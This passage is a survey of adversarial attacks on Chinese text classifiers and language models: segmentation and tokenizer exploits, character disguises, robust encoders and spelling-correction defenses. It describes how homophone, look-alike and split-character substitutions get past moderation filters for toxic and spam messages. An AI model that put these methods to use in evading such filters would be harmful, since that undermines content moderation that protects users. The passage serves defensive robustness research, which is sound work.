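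In an invented example, 研究 occurs 400 times per million words, 生命 120 times, 研究生 40 times and 命 ("fate") by itself 60 times. Both plausible divisions end in 起源, so only the first two words matter. 研究 / 生命 scores 400 × 120 = 48,000 and 研究生 / 命 scores 40 × 60 = 2,400, so the correct division wins by 20 to 1. The calculation uses only word frequency and doesn't measure whether the words make sense together.

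For words missing from its dictionary, jieba falls back on a hidden Markov model, which estimates how likely each character is to begin, continue or end a word. The model can join leftover characters into a "word" that no dictionary contains.

### How one edit spreads

Replacing 命 (mìng) with 名 (míng, "name") changes only the tone, so a reader can still sound out the phrase. But 生名 isn't a word, so 生 must either stand alone or join 研究. If 生 occurs by itself 200 times per million words, the probability of the division 研究 / 生 / 名 has one more small factor than that of 研究生 / 名, and is 500 times lower.

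| Text | Division | Words the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| 研究生命起源 | 研究 / 生命 / 起源 | study, life, origin |
| 研究生名起源 | 研究生 / 名 / 起源 | graduate student, name, origin |

The edit changed only 生命, but 研究 disappeared as well. A word-based classifier loses two of its three features and gains two misleading ones, so it might label the text as education instead of science. A character-based classifier would still receive five of the six original characters. Inserting a symbol between 生 and 命 would break up 研究 in the same way without replacing any character.

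Segmentation errors also occur in ordinary posts. *Incorporating Uncertain Segmentation Information into Chinese NER for Social Media Text* (2020) discusses a post by someone annoyed at being wished 早生贵女, "a daughter soon". The usual phrase is 早生贵子, "a son soon". With 女 ("daughter") in place of 子, the segmenter returned 早 / 生贵 / 女真 / 是. It joined 女 to the first character of the next word, 真是 ("really"), producing 女真, the name of the Jurchen people of northeast Asia. It also produced 生贵, which isn't a word. If a classifier has no vector for a non-word like this, it may receive only the unknown token.

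The task in that study was to find names and other references to people and things, such as 女 as a reference to a person. With a single segmentation as input, a model made more mistakes about where such references begin and end than about their type. A model that received all the candidate words made fewer mistakes of both kinds, and boundary mistakes were no longer the majority. Supplying all the candidates is a partial defense, since the right words usually remain among them even when the segmenter's first choice is wrong. After the edit to 名, the candidates would still include 研究 but not 生命.

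### Which segmenters fail most

*ERAS* (Li and Hao, 2024) measured how well segmenters handle strings that are ambiguous by themselves but not in their sentence. For example, 留心机 could be divided as 留心 / 机 ("take note of / machine") or 留 / 心机 ("with / caution"), but only the second division is grammatical in the test sentence. Li and Hao generated 203,944 pairs of ambiguous sentences and unambiguous paraphrases from 39 templates, then counted how often each segmenter divided the three characters correctly.

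| Segmenter | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Longest match | 64.1% | 100.0% |
| jieba | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| PKUSEG | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| BERT, four versions | 81.8% to 88.6% | 94.4% to 99.3% |

The BERT segmenters use the whole sentence as context and did better, but they still failed on 11% to 18% of the ambiguous strings. The same four models score between 96.5 and 98.3 out of 100 on standard segmentation tests, so a good score doesn't rule out a weakness that an attacker could look for. But the sentences are somewhat stilted, and Li and Hao chose them for their ambiguity, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary text. They also didn't try to create ambiguity by altering characters.

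### Character-based and word-based models under Argot

If segmentation spreads the damage, a classifier that reads single characters should be harder to attack. It may also be more accurate on unaltered text. *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?* (2019) compared word-based and character-based models on four tasks, and the character-based ones consistently did better. The paper's explanation is that many words occur too rarely in the training data for a model to learn them well, and that more words than characters fall outside its vocabulary. An attack that breaks words makes this problem worse.

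Zhang and colleagues concluded from Argot's results that character-based models are generally more robust. Their CNN results support this, with attack success rates of 93.7% against character-based models and 98.3% against word-based ones, but their LSTM results don't (99.7% and 99.1%).

The number of changes an attack needs is a better argument for character-based models. For both types of network, Argot had to alter 13% to 14% of the text to fool the character-based version but only 9% to fool the word-based one. The difference was much larger in the targeted attack on news articles. Averaged over all twenty pairs of topics, the attack changed about 20% of the characters against the character-based CNN and under 5% against the word-based one, with success rates of 98.0% and 99.4%. In a 1,000-character article, that means about 200 changes instead of fewer than 50, so a reader is much more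 likely to notice them.

Shuffling the characters within a word contributed more to attacks on word-based models, while substituting look-alike characters contributed more to attacks on character-based ones. The shuffling result fits how the models read text. When 计算 ("calculate") becomes 算计 ("scheme"), a character-based model receives the same two characters in another order, but a word-based model receives an unrelated word.

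The comparison probably favors character-based classifiers somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues used jieba for both the attack and the word-based classifiers. Both divided each text in the same way, so every word that Argot ranked and altered was also one of the classifier's features. Some of that advantage would disappear if the classifier used a different segmenter.

### An attack that needs no segmenter

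The attacker can avoid segmentation too. In *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2020) built a vocabulary of 60,000 "pieces" directly from frequent strings in raw text, then trained a BERT-type model to predict pieces from context. Of these pieces, 9% are single characters, 44% have two characters and the rest are longer, including whole phrases such as 这个问题 ("this problem").

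The attack ranks the pieces by importance and tries the model's twelve most likely replacements for the top ones. For 今天 ("today"), the candidates include the synonym 今日, the longer 今天的 ("today's") and 今 ("now"). Like Argot's synonyms, these are ordinary expressions rather than disguised versions of the original words. Some replacements change the facts. In one court record, the attack changed "injured" to "seriously injured", and the classifier's label changed from intentional injury to drunk driving.

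The attacks targeted a character-based Chinese BERT on 200 texts from each of four datasets. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after attacks that replaced single characters, words found by jieba, or pieces.

| Dataset | Original | Characters | Words | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App descriptions (IflyTek) | 60.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Weibo posts | 92.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
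| News (Sogou) | 93.5% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 18.5% |
| Court decisions | 93.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The piece-level attack did slightly less damage than the character-level and word-level attacks in every dataset, but human judges rated its output a little more fluent, at 4.2 to 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.8 to 4.5 for the character-level attack. Most of these differences are small for a sample of 200 texts. More importantly, all three attacks defeated a classifier that has no segmenter.

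### Does dropping the segmenter help?

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020) attacked Chinese BERT classifiers using full access to the models' weights. Their method shifts the characters' vectors slightly in the direction that most weakens the correct label, then replaces each shifted vector with that of the nearest real character. A penalty keeps the shifts small, so most characters stay the same.

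On news headlines, accuracy fell from 91.8% to zero with an average of 1.6 changed characters. On descriptions of financial accounts, which average 94 characters, it fell from 88.6% to zero with 2.6 changes. Random replacement of two or three characters succeeded only 4% and 0.6% of the time, so almost all of the effect came from the search. Altered texts made for one BERT classifier also worked on others, but less well, with the untargeted attack lowering their accuracy to 57% on headlines and 55% on account descriptions.

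In one headline, 女老板 ("the female owner") was changed to 庾老板 ("owner Yu"), and the classifier's label changed from society to entertainment. In the training data, the surname 庾 appeared only in entertainment news, because a celebrity has that name. Wang, Pan and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on individual characters like this one. If so, a single edit can cause a misclassification without moving any word boundaries.

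But these substitutes don't have to sound or look like the originals. A reader who sees 庾老板 cannot recover "female". When ten native speakers chose between the correct label and one wrong one, they were right for 84% of original texts and 80% of altered ones, so the topic usually survived. Many of the altered texts probably keep their label but not their full meaning, and so meet only half the definition of an adversarial example. Argot, which was limited to disguises and synonyms and had no access to the weights, had to change about a third of the characters to fool BERT-type models.

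Removing the segmenter doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a character-based model still has to learn which characters belong together. Li and Hao tested this with sentiment classifiers, using sentences in which a wrong division produces a false word with a different emotional tone from the true one. If a classifier's score shifts toward the tone of the false word, the classifier has in effect divided the sentence wrongly. The character-based models made such errors, and adding information about word boundaries during training reduced them on these sentences.

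### Tokenizers as segmenters

Large language models have no separate segmenter, but their tokenizers group frequent Chinese strings into single tokens, so they can also put boundaries in the wrong place. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because one wrong character breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, looked for correctly written sentences that cause the same problem. They paired words so that the end of one and the start of the next form a "trap word" in the model's vocabulary. For example, 研究 followed by 生命 contains 研究生. They found 1.76 million such pairs using the vocabulary of Qwen-7B, a Chinese model, and had GPT-4 write sentences and questions for 8,000 of them. The team kept sentences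 where the trap word appeared as a token in both the input and a model's answer, and 231 remained after a manual check. They report that these sentences also led stronger models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-max, to give wrong answers.

This shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are, because the team selected for them. It also doesn't prove that the tokens caused the errors. A sentence that is easy to divide wrongly might mislead a model even if every character were a separate token, just as such sentences misled the character-based sentiment classifiers.

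Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the tokens' effect in *Broken Tokens?*. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct identical Chinese questions twice, once split into its normal tokens and once into single characters, with no extra training for the second version.

| Test | Normal tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese MMLU (exam questions) | 77.8% | 74.2% |
| Chinese GSM (school mathematics) | 78.8% | 76.8% |

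Without any of its multi-character tokens, the model scored only 3.6 and 2.0 points lower. Most of the damage an altered character does to a model like this therefore probably comes from the wrong character itself, and little from the breakup of familiar tokens.

However, cutting text into single characters only removes boundary information, while the tokens 研究生 / 命 supply a false boundary. A direct test would compare a model's answers when the same sentence is given with the correct tokens and with the trap word. Zheng and colleagues also tested only one model in Chinese, on exam and mathematics questions rather than classification. In their English experiments, models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests, produced mostly nonsense when the input was cut into characters. The small losses for Qwen may therefore not carry over to BERT-type classifiers,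 which lack that training.

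## Chinese encoders that read sound and shape

When an attacker replaces 理 with 李, even a model without a segmenter receives the wrong character. Both are pronounced lǐ, but the model has a separate vector for each. Several research groups have changed the model's input so that characters that sound or look alike produce similar vectors. Argot tested this on a small classifier, where it lowered the attack's success rate by less than five percentage points. Later versions build sound and shape into an encoder, the part of a BERT-type model that turns a text into vectors for a classifier.

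### ChineseBERT: three vectors per character

*ChineseBERT* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines three vectors for each character. The first is the usual character vector, which the model learns from context. The second is a glyph vector, which a layer of weights computes from 24-by-24-pixel images of the character in three fonts. The third is a pinyin vector. A program uses the context to choose the character's pronunciation and spells it as letters plus a tone symbol, and a small network then detects patterns in neighboring symbols.

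If *c*, *g* and *p* are the character, glyph and pinyin vectors, the encoder's input for a character is

*W*₁*c* + *W*₂*g* + *W*₃*p*,

where the *W*s are matrices of learned weights. When 李 replaces 理, *p* stays the same, so the input changes by *W*₁(*c*′ − *c*) + *W*₂(*g*′ − *g*). The two characters share only part of their input, and as with the small classifier in the Argot tests, training on correctly written text gives the model little reason to rely on that part.

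Sun and colleagues designed ChineseBERT to improve accuracy rather than to resist attacks, and their paper reports no tests against attacks. Pinyin helps a model tell apart the two readings of 乐, lè ("happy") and yuè ("music"), and the glyph shows that 河 ("river") and 湖 ("lake") share the component for water. In finding names in text, the model's F1 fell from 81.7 to 80.1 without the glyph vectors and to 80.5 without the pinyin vectors.

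In *RoChBert*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) later attacked ChineseBERT with substitutes that sound or look like the original characters. When at most 20% of the characters could be changed, an attack based on TextBugger succeeded on 43% of product and hotel reviews with ChineseBERT and 69% with an ordinary BERT. On film comments, the rates were nearly equal, at 59% for ChineseBERT and 60% for BERT. Without the limit, the attack succeeded on 92% of film comments with ChineseBERT and 79% with BERT. Sound and shape vectors therefore helped on some texts but didn't make the model reliably harder to attack.

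### RoCBert: practice on attacked copies

Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RoCBert*, also gave an encoder sound and shape, but they trained it on altered sentences as well. Their program makes an attacked copy of each sentence as follows:

1. Choose how many characters to alter, on average 15%. Su and colleagues found by manual checks that higher rates made sentences harder to read.
2. Choose which ones. The program deletes each word and measures how much harder the sentence becomes for a language model to predict. Characters in more informative words are more likely to be chosen.
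3. Apply a random change. Chinese characters can become homophones, look-alikes, split characters, pinyin or synonyms. Any character can also change places with its neighbor, disappear, gain an extra character beside it or turn into a similar-looking symbol.
4. Possibly change the result again. The probability of *k* changes in a row is 0.7 × 0.3^(*k* − 1), so 70% of the chosen characters change once, 21% twice and about 6% three times.

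For example, 科比 (Kēbǐ, the basketball player Kobe Bryant) can become "kebi" and then "keb1".

Training then pulls the vector of each sentence toward that of its attacked copy and pushes it away from those of other sentences. This is the contrastive objective. Let *a* be the similarity between a sentence and its attacked copy, and *b*ⱼ its similarity to another sentence *j* in the same training batch. In its usual form, the loss for the sentence is

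*L* = −log [ e^(*a*/*τ*) / (e^(*a*/*τ*) + Σⱼ e^(*b*ⱼ/*τ*)) ].

The similarities are cosines, which equal 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. (The published formula has the sentence's similarity to itself in the denominator in place of *a*, probably by mistake.) The constant *τ* controls how much small differences count. Su and colleagues set it to 0.01, so a rise of 0.01 in similarity multiplies a term by about 2.7. For example, if the attacked copy has a similarity of 0.90 and the only other close sentence has 0.88, the loss is log(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.13. If the other sentence has 0.92 instead, the loss is about 2.13, which produces a much stronger push to move the vectors.

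The objective assumes that the copy means the same as the original, which isn't always true. Deleting 不 ("not") from 不好 ("not good") leaves 好 ("good"), so the loss pulls two opposite statements together. RoCBert gives equal weight to the standard BERT task of predicting hidden characters.

The encoder's inputs resemble ChineseBERT's. The sound vector is the sum of the vectors for the pinyin letters, which ignores their order, so *guo* and *gou* get the same vector, although most syllables remain distinct. The shape vector comes from an image-recognition network, and separate contrastive training first brings the vectors of similar-looking characters closer together. For a split character, this training uses the sum of the two parts' vectors. Sound and shape enter the encoder at an early layer rather than at the very start, so the model can use some context to weight each.

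### RoCBert's results

Su and colleagues compared RoCBert with five other Chinese encoders, including ChineseBERT, on five tasks. They used three black-box attacks, each limited to 20% of the text. ADV is their own program for making attacked copies, TextFooler replaces important words with similar ones, and Argot is described earlier. Each cell shows RoCBert's accuracy in percent, followed by the best score among the other five.

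| Task | Unaltered | ADV | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 91.5 / 91.3 | 81.6 / 60.1 | 83.1 / 65.7 | 68.4 / 47.8 |
| News topics | 58.6 / 57.7 | 57.1 / 55.7 | 52.1 / 51.0 | 52.2 / 50.3 |
| Matching questions | 75.5 / 75.4 | 74.1 / 72.6 | 63.0 / 57.9 | 62.2 / 52.4 |
| Keywords of papers | 83.8 / 82.7 | 82.6 / 79.5 | 69.3 / 63.5 | 63.1 / 53.8 |
| Inference | 81.3 / 82.2 | 74.1 / 72.3 | 60.0 / 52.9 | 55.2 / 47.2 |

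RoCBert scored highest under every attack and lost almost nothing on unaltered text. Its lead ranged from about one point on news topics to more than twenty on reviews. Su and colleagues used only 2,000 training examples for the reviews, which may have left the other models unusually easy to attack.

They also collected 2,000 toxic messages from a chat platform, about 90% of which users had disguised, and added 2,000 harmless ones. RoCBert classified 87.1% of the test messages correctly, compared with 85.9% for the next best model. The test set was a tenth of the messages, so the difference is about five messages. Su and colleagues attribute the small gap to fine-tuning, which trained every model on disguised messages. If so, fine-tuning other models on disguised text removes much of RoCBert's advantage.

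To find out which parts of RoCBert mattered, they trained smaller-scale versions and tested them on news topics.

| Version | Unaltered | ADV | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.4 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 44.6 |
| Without shape | 53.4 | 51.2 | 45.5 | 41.9 |
| Without sound | 54.7 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 42.1 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 54.6 | 48.6 | 38.6 | 33.8 |

Under the Argot attack, removing sound or shape lowered performance by less than three points, while removing the contrastive loss, which trains the model on attacked copies, lowered it by almost eleven. This training therefore contributed much more than the extra inputs. That also fits ChineseBERT's weaker results, since it has both inputs but no such training. Using shape vectors without their separate round of training was slightly worse than using none.

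### Graphs of similar characters

Another approach is to list similar characters in advance. Li and colleagues proposed AdvGraph, a network of 3,000 common characters with an edge between any two that sound or look alike. It comes from the study discussed earlier that tested a spelling corrector on disguised spam and film comments.

Two characters get a sound edge if their pinyin is identical or becomes identical when one letter is removed. This links *shan* with *san* and *shen* with *sheng*, but not *nan* with *lan*, where one letter replaces another. The later graph by Ma and colleagues covers that case too. For shape, Li and colleagues trained an image network on 10,000 hand-labeled triplets, each with a character *x*, a similar one *x*⁺ and a dissimilar one *x*⁻. If *h* is the network's output, the loss for a triplet is

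max(0, ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*⁺)‖² − ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*⁻)‖² + *α*).

The loss reaches zero only when the dissimilar character is farther away than the similar one by at least the margin *α*. Each character then gets edges to the ten characters that look most like it.

The node2vec method takes random walks along the graph's edges and gives similar vectors to characters that often appear close together on these walks, so it can capture indirect links. For example, 理 (lǐ, "reason") sounds like 李 (lǐ, a surname), which looks like 季 (jì, "season"), so 理 and 季 are two steps apart. The classifier processes the ordinary vectors and the graph vectors in separate networks and uses both outputs to classify the text.

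With AdvGraph, the same small LSTM classifier reached 89.8% accuracy on spam advertisements that users had disguised, 15.5 points higher than with the spelling corrector. On disguised film comments, it reached 83.9%, 12.4 points higher. AdvGraph also protected better against an attack that searched for changes by querying the whole system and could alter up to four words per text. The attack succeeded 39.2% of the time on one task and 40.3% on the other, while the corrector had barely lowered the attack's success rate from about 76%.

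The disguised texts were all spam advertisements or negative comments, so these tests can't show how often AdvGraph misclassifies harmless text with odd spelling. But the LSTM's accuracy on ordinary text rose slightly.

RoChBert extends the graph to 7,707 characters and adds it to BERT. An image network can miss pairs such as 采 (cǎi, "pick") and 菜 (cài, "vegetable"), because the extra component at the top of 菜 pushes the rest down. RoChBert therefore also compares stroke order, since such pairs share a long sequence of strokes. It collects candidate pairs from Argot's method, AdvGraph and an earlier study, and keeps those that are similar enough. The resulting graph has 109,706 edges, of which 32,894 link characters that sound alike and 81,108 link characters that look alike, so about 4,300 pairs presumably do both.

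RoChBert adds information from the graph after BERT has processed the text, wrong characters included. It condenses the graph vectors for the whole text into a single vector, attaches that vector to each of BERT's outputs, and combines the two in another layer. This requires no new pretraining, so RoChBert works with existing BERT models. During fine-tuning, it also trains on attacked texts, including the partly altered versions that the attack produced before the label flipped.

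Zhang and colleagues tested these parts on film comments with their version of TextBugger.

| Model | Success rate, no limit | Success rate, at most 20% changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.8% | 60.2% |
| Graph only | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| Attacked texts only | 68.0% | 48.0% |
| Both, simply joined | 73.2% | 19.4% |
| RoChBert | 36.4% | 29.2% |

The graph alone helped much less than AdvGraph had helped the older classifier. RoChBert did best when the attack could make unlimited changes, but joining the graph vectors to BERT's outputs did better under the 20% limit, which is arguably the more relevant test because readers may not understand texts with more changes. RoChBert also had a drawback on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The texts from the searched attacks lowered BERT's accuracy there from 71.6% to about 67.5%, although accuracy on reviews and news hardly changed.

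### One set of tokens for all homophones

*Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubChar, a tokenizer that can convert each character to pinyin with a tone mark, then cut the resulting string into frequent pieces. A piece can be part of a syllable or a phrase of several characters. The standard version adds a number to distinguish homophones. A variant called NoIndex leaves it out, so 理解 and 李姐 (both lǐjiě) produce the same tokens.

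If *t* is the tokenizer and *m* is the rest of the model, then

*t*(*x*) = *t*(*x*′) implies *m*(*t*(*x*)) = *m*(*t*(*x*′)).

An exact homophone swap can't change the output as long as the tokenizer gives each character the same reading in the original and altered texts. This holds for any number of swaps and any search method, and it requires no training on attacks.

Si and colleagues confirmed this by replacing random characters in news titles with homophones. The table shows accuracy in percent for different shares of replaced characters.

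| Tokenizer | None | 15% | 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 64.1 | 59.0 | 25.2 |
| SubChar, standard pinyin | 63.7 | 56.7 | 27.5 |
| SubChar, NoIndex | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

The standard version did no better than single characters at moderate rates, so the protection comes from discarding the information that distinguishes homophones, not from pinyin alone.

That information is sometimes useful. The words for "he" (他), "she" (她) and "it" (它) are all pronounced tā, so NoIndex gives them the same token. It also can't distinguish 意义 (yìyì, "meaning") from 异议 (yìyì, "objection") except by context. On unaltered text, NoIndex lost surprisingly little accuracy. It scored 0.8 points lower than the single-character tokenizer on news titles and 0.5 points lower on inference, but 0.5 points higher on a reading test. The loss could be larger in moderation, where an innocent word may sound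 exactly like an insult.

The guarantee also doesn't cover most of the other disguises. NoIndex keeps tones, so 北京 (Běijīng) and 背景 (bèijǐng) still differ. Dropping the tones would merge them but also make many more characters indistinguishable. Even without tones, 三 (sān, "three") and 山 (shān, "mountain") would still differ. Near-homophones like these made up most of the offensive disguises in the RedNote comments that Guo and colleagues studied.

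Attacks that change a character's shape can also get past NoIndex. Splitting 好 into 女子 changes the pinyin from *hǎo* to *nǚzǐ*, and replacing 李 with 季 changes it from *lǐ* to *jì*. NoIndex stops a look-alike substitution only if both characters have the same sound and tone, as 很 and 狠 do.

Ordinary typing errors show the same gap. For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people retype Chinese sentences quickly without correcting mistakes. One person typed the initials "yjl" for 要尽力 (yào jìnlì, "must do one's best") and got 药剂量 (yào jìliàng, "drug dose"). The two phrases share their initials but not their full pinyin. Two judges compared real typing errors with random homophones from a dictionary and found the real errors more plausible 87.5% of the time. People tend to mistype whole words, while the random substitutions replaced single characters.

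The SubChar paper also tested the standard pinyin version on spoken questions that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. Accuracy at recognizing questions with the same meaning fell from 73.2% to 45.2% for the pinyin version and from 73.0% to 44.1% for the single-character tokenizer, a difference of only about one point. The paper didn't report results for NoIndex on this test.

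### Familiar attacks and unfamiliar ones

RoCBert's training copies contain all five kinds of change that Argot uses, and ADV is the program that made those copies. The other encoders weren't trained on such copies, so the results don't show how well RoCBert would handle a kind of change absent from its training.

The results do show that training on random changes helps against an attack that searches for effective ones, since RoCBert hadn't trained on Argot's searches. Su and colleagues also trained the best competing model for each task on texts from the same attack used in the test. Without that extra training, RoCBert did about as well, and sometimes better. Pretraining on random changes can therefore replace training on a particular attack, at least when both involve similar changes.

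To test RoChBert against what they called unknown attacks, Zhang and colleagues trained it on texts from TextBugger, then attacked it with PWWS, which ranks words differently. With at most 20% of the characters changed, PWWS succeeded on 28% of reviews instead of 68%, and on 27% of film comments instead of 61%. But both attacks used the same strategy to choose similar-sounding and similar-looking substitutes, so they differed only in how they searched.

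They left splitting and inserted symbols out of the tests, arguing that simple rules could filter them. That may work for unusual symbols, but it is less convincing for splits, because 女子 is an ordinary word and a rule that always turned it into 好 would damage normal text. A stricter test would exclude one kind of change, such as splitting, from training and then use it in the attack.

This objection applies less to AdvGraph. Its graph still relies on disguises preserving sound or shape, but Li and colleagues tested it on disguises that users had invented. Its large gains on these are better evidence of practical value than results on generated texts, though they were measured with older classifiers on only two tasks.

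### Retests and language models

Xiong, Qing and colleagues (2024) retested RoCBert while developing their graph method, CHANGE, in *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration*. They also tested MacBERT, a Chinese encoder without sound or shape inputs. The table compares both groups' scores under Argot.

| Task | MacBERT, Su and colleagues | RoCBert, Su and colleagues | MacBERT, Xiong and colleagues | RoCBert, Xiong and colleagues |
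|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 41.9 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| Matching questions | 50.8 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 62.1 |

RoCBert's lead over MacBERT shrank from more than ten points to less than one in the retest. RoCBert's scores hardly changed, while MacBERT's were about ten points higher. Su and colleagues report accuracy and Xiong and colleagues report macro F1, but it would be odd for this difference to affect only one model. A weaker version of Argot or different fine-tuning could also have helped MacBERT. RoCBert's large lead in the original paper may not hold under other test conditions.

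CHANGE uses its graph more directly than AdvGraph or RoChBert. It marks the characters to which a language model assigns the lowest probability in context, uses the graph to find characters each might have replaced, and adds these candidates to the end of the input. If 筷 ("chopsticks") appears in a message about a parcel, the model also receives 快, which belongs in 快递 (kuàidì, "express delivery"). Each candidate can interact only with the character it might correct, so wrong candidates affect the rest of the sentence less. Xiong and colleagues also trained the encoders further on altered text.

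Under the Argot attack, CHANGE raised MacBERT's score by 2.7 points on both tasks, putting MacBERT ahead of plain RoCBert. It raised RoCBert's scores by 2.4 points on news topics and 1.0 on matching questions. An existing encoder can gain as much from a graph and a little extra training as from RoCBert's more computationally demanding pretraining.

Xiong and colleagues also collected 2,000 fraudulent or otherwise harmful text messages, about 90% of them disguised, and 2,000 harmless ones. RoCBert's F1 was 85.9 and MacBERT's was 84.7. CHANGE raised these to 87.6 and 87.0. These differences are again small for a test set of about 400 messages. If the test set was balanced like the full collection, the published precision and recall imply that both models wrongly flagged about 27% of the harmless messages without CHANGE and about 25% with it. An encoder can therefore recognize nearly all the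 disguised messages and still flag many harmless ones.

Finally, they compared RoCBert with a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on news topics. GPT-3.5's score fell from 43.7 on unaltered titles to 37.5 under Argot, while the score of RoCBert with the graph fell only from 56.9 to 54.3. But GPT-3.5 was 13 points behind before the attack, probably because the encoder had trained on tens of thousands of labeled titles and GPT-3.5 had not. That version of GPT-3.5 is also long outdated. Wang and colleagues tested much newer language models with SinoGlyphBench, but they included none of these encoders, so their results can't show which approach now handles disguised text better.

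## Correcting the text before classifying it

A platform can restore the original text before classifying it, instead of building a classifier that tolerates altered characters. This approach, called input purification, works with an existing classifier. Spelling correctors made for ordinary typing errors have done little against deliberate disguises, but programs trained on disguises do much better, at least on the kinds they were trained on.

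### How Chinese spelling correction works

Chinese typing software offers only real characters, so a typing error usually produces a real character that doesn't fit the sentence. A corrector has to find that character, then choose a replacement that fits the context and sounds or looks like the wrong one.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Glyph-Phonetic Information for Chinese Spell Checking*, give the example 我要去城南贝我的奶奶, "I'm going to the south of the city to shell my grandmother". Both 见 (jiàn, "see") and 接 (jiē, "pick up") would make sense in place of 贝 (bèi, "shell"), but only 见 looks like it. If *x* is the written character and *y* a candidate, one can write the choice as

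score(*y*) = *P*(*y* | context) × *P*(*x* | *y*),

where the second factor is the probability that someone who means *y* writes *x*. Suppose the context gives 接 a probability of 0.5 and 见 0.3, but people write 贝 once in 1,000 times when they mean 见 and once in 100,000 times when they mean 接. Then 见 wins by 60 to 1.

The written character is also a candidate. Nearly everyone who means 贝 writes 贝, so its second factor is close to 1, and the corrector replaces it only if the context makes it very improbable. A rare name or a new slang word can be just as improbable as a mistake, so the corrector may change it even when it is correct.

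Most recent correctors don't calculate the two factors separately. They are BERT-type models that learn the combination from pairs of wrong and corrected sentences.

### One character out for each character in

A typical BERT-type corrector returns one character for each character it receives. This works for a homophone but not for most other disguises, as 加油 (jiāyóu, "good luck") shows:

| Received | Units received | Characters needed |
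|---|---|---|
| 家油 | 2 | 2 |
| 力口油 | 3 | 2 |
| jiayou | 6 letters | 2 |

For 家油, the model changes 家 to 加 and copies 油. For 力口油, it must fill three positions, so it can't merge 力 and 口 into 加. Changing 力 to 加 gives 加口油, with a stray 口 ("mouth"). A model that generates a new sentence one character at a time doesn't have this problem, because it can stop whenever the sentence is complete.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared both types on test sets of 1,000 sentences, about half of which contained errors. PLOME, a BERT-type corrector trained on similar-sounding and similar-looking characters, had an F1 of 59.7 on the full-pinyin set but only 3.2 on the split-character set. The pinyin set also contains ordinary wrong characters, which may explain the higher score. The team's own generator, LIMIT, scored 84.6 on pinyin and 93.2 on split characters. Other BERT-type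 correctors reached 47 to 54 on split characters, perhaps because fine-tuning had taught them to leave surplus positions blank.

### Do correctors use sound and shape?

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the character vectors of Chinese language models contain information about shape and sound. They trained a small classifier to tell from two characters' vectors whether one character is a component of the other. It was right 75% of the time with BERT's vectors, compared with 49% with random vectors. A similar classifier, trained to tell whether two characters share a pronunciation, did little better than chance except with vectors from ChineseBERT, which takes pinyin as an input. Training BERT on spelling correction hardly changed the result for shape.

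They then tested whether correctors use the wrong character as a clue. They hid that character, selected the sentences in which the model then ranked a wrong answer above the right one, and showed the character again. If the right answer moved ahead, the wrong character had helped. For BERT, the right answer moved ahead in 92% of the selected sentences.

Most of that came from memorization. Of the 824 pairs of wrong and right characters in the standard test data, 799 also appeared in the training data. When the team removed the shared pairs from training, the 92% fell to 42%, and BERT's F1 for correction fell from 72.7 to 33.3. Two correctors built to use sound or shape, PLOME and ReaLiSe, still benefited from the wrong character in about 80% of the selected sentences, but their F1 scores were only 39.7 and 28.1. Evidently, these models can use the resemblance and still fail to find the right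 character. An attacker can choose pairs that no training set contains, so the lower scores better indicate how a corrector would perform under attack.

### Honest mistakes and chosen ones

Even unintentional errors are hard to correct. For READIN, Si and colleagues collected speech transcription errors as well as the typing errors described earlier. Ten people from different regions read test sentences into their phones in their own accents, and commercial software transcribed the recordings. Of the typing errors they analyzed, 56% came from choosing the wrong word in the typing software's list and 44% from entering the wrong pinyin.

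A Chinese RoBERTa model recognized 79% of question pairs with the same meaning in the original text, 43% after people had retyped the questions and 28% after people had read them aloud to speech software. A commercial spelling corrector lowered the score on typed questions to 40% and left the score on spoken ones unchanged. It probably found so little to change in the spoken questions because speech software already favors likely words, so its errors tend to fit the context. In other tasks, the corrector slightly improved translation and the conversion of typed questions into database queries, but it did not improve reading comprehension.

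Deliberate disguises cause further problems for a corrector trained on honest mistakes:

- The hidden word is often rare in the training text. As Ma and colleagues point out in their paper on disguised abuse, correctors learn from fairly standard language, so the context factor works against the abusive word that the writer intended.
- The writer disguises the words that matter most, while typing errors fall anywhere.
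- Nobody splits a character or puts a symbol inside a word by choosing the wrong entry from a list, so the training data has no examples of these changes.
- A writer can try again until a disguise works.

Ma and colleagues tested correction on ToxiCloakCN, a set of Chinese comments in which a program inserted homophones. SCOPE, a corrector trained to predict pronunciation, had an F1 of 2.2 for restoring disguised characters, and 11.7 after fine-tuning on hate speech. Ma and colleagues' own method reached 75.0. The scoring may exaggerate the gap. The program replaced about 30% of the characters in each comment, but the scoring counts only 2.6% of the characters as disguised, so a general corrector could lose points for correctly restoring an ordinary word.

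### TextShield: translating disguised text back

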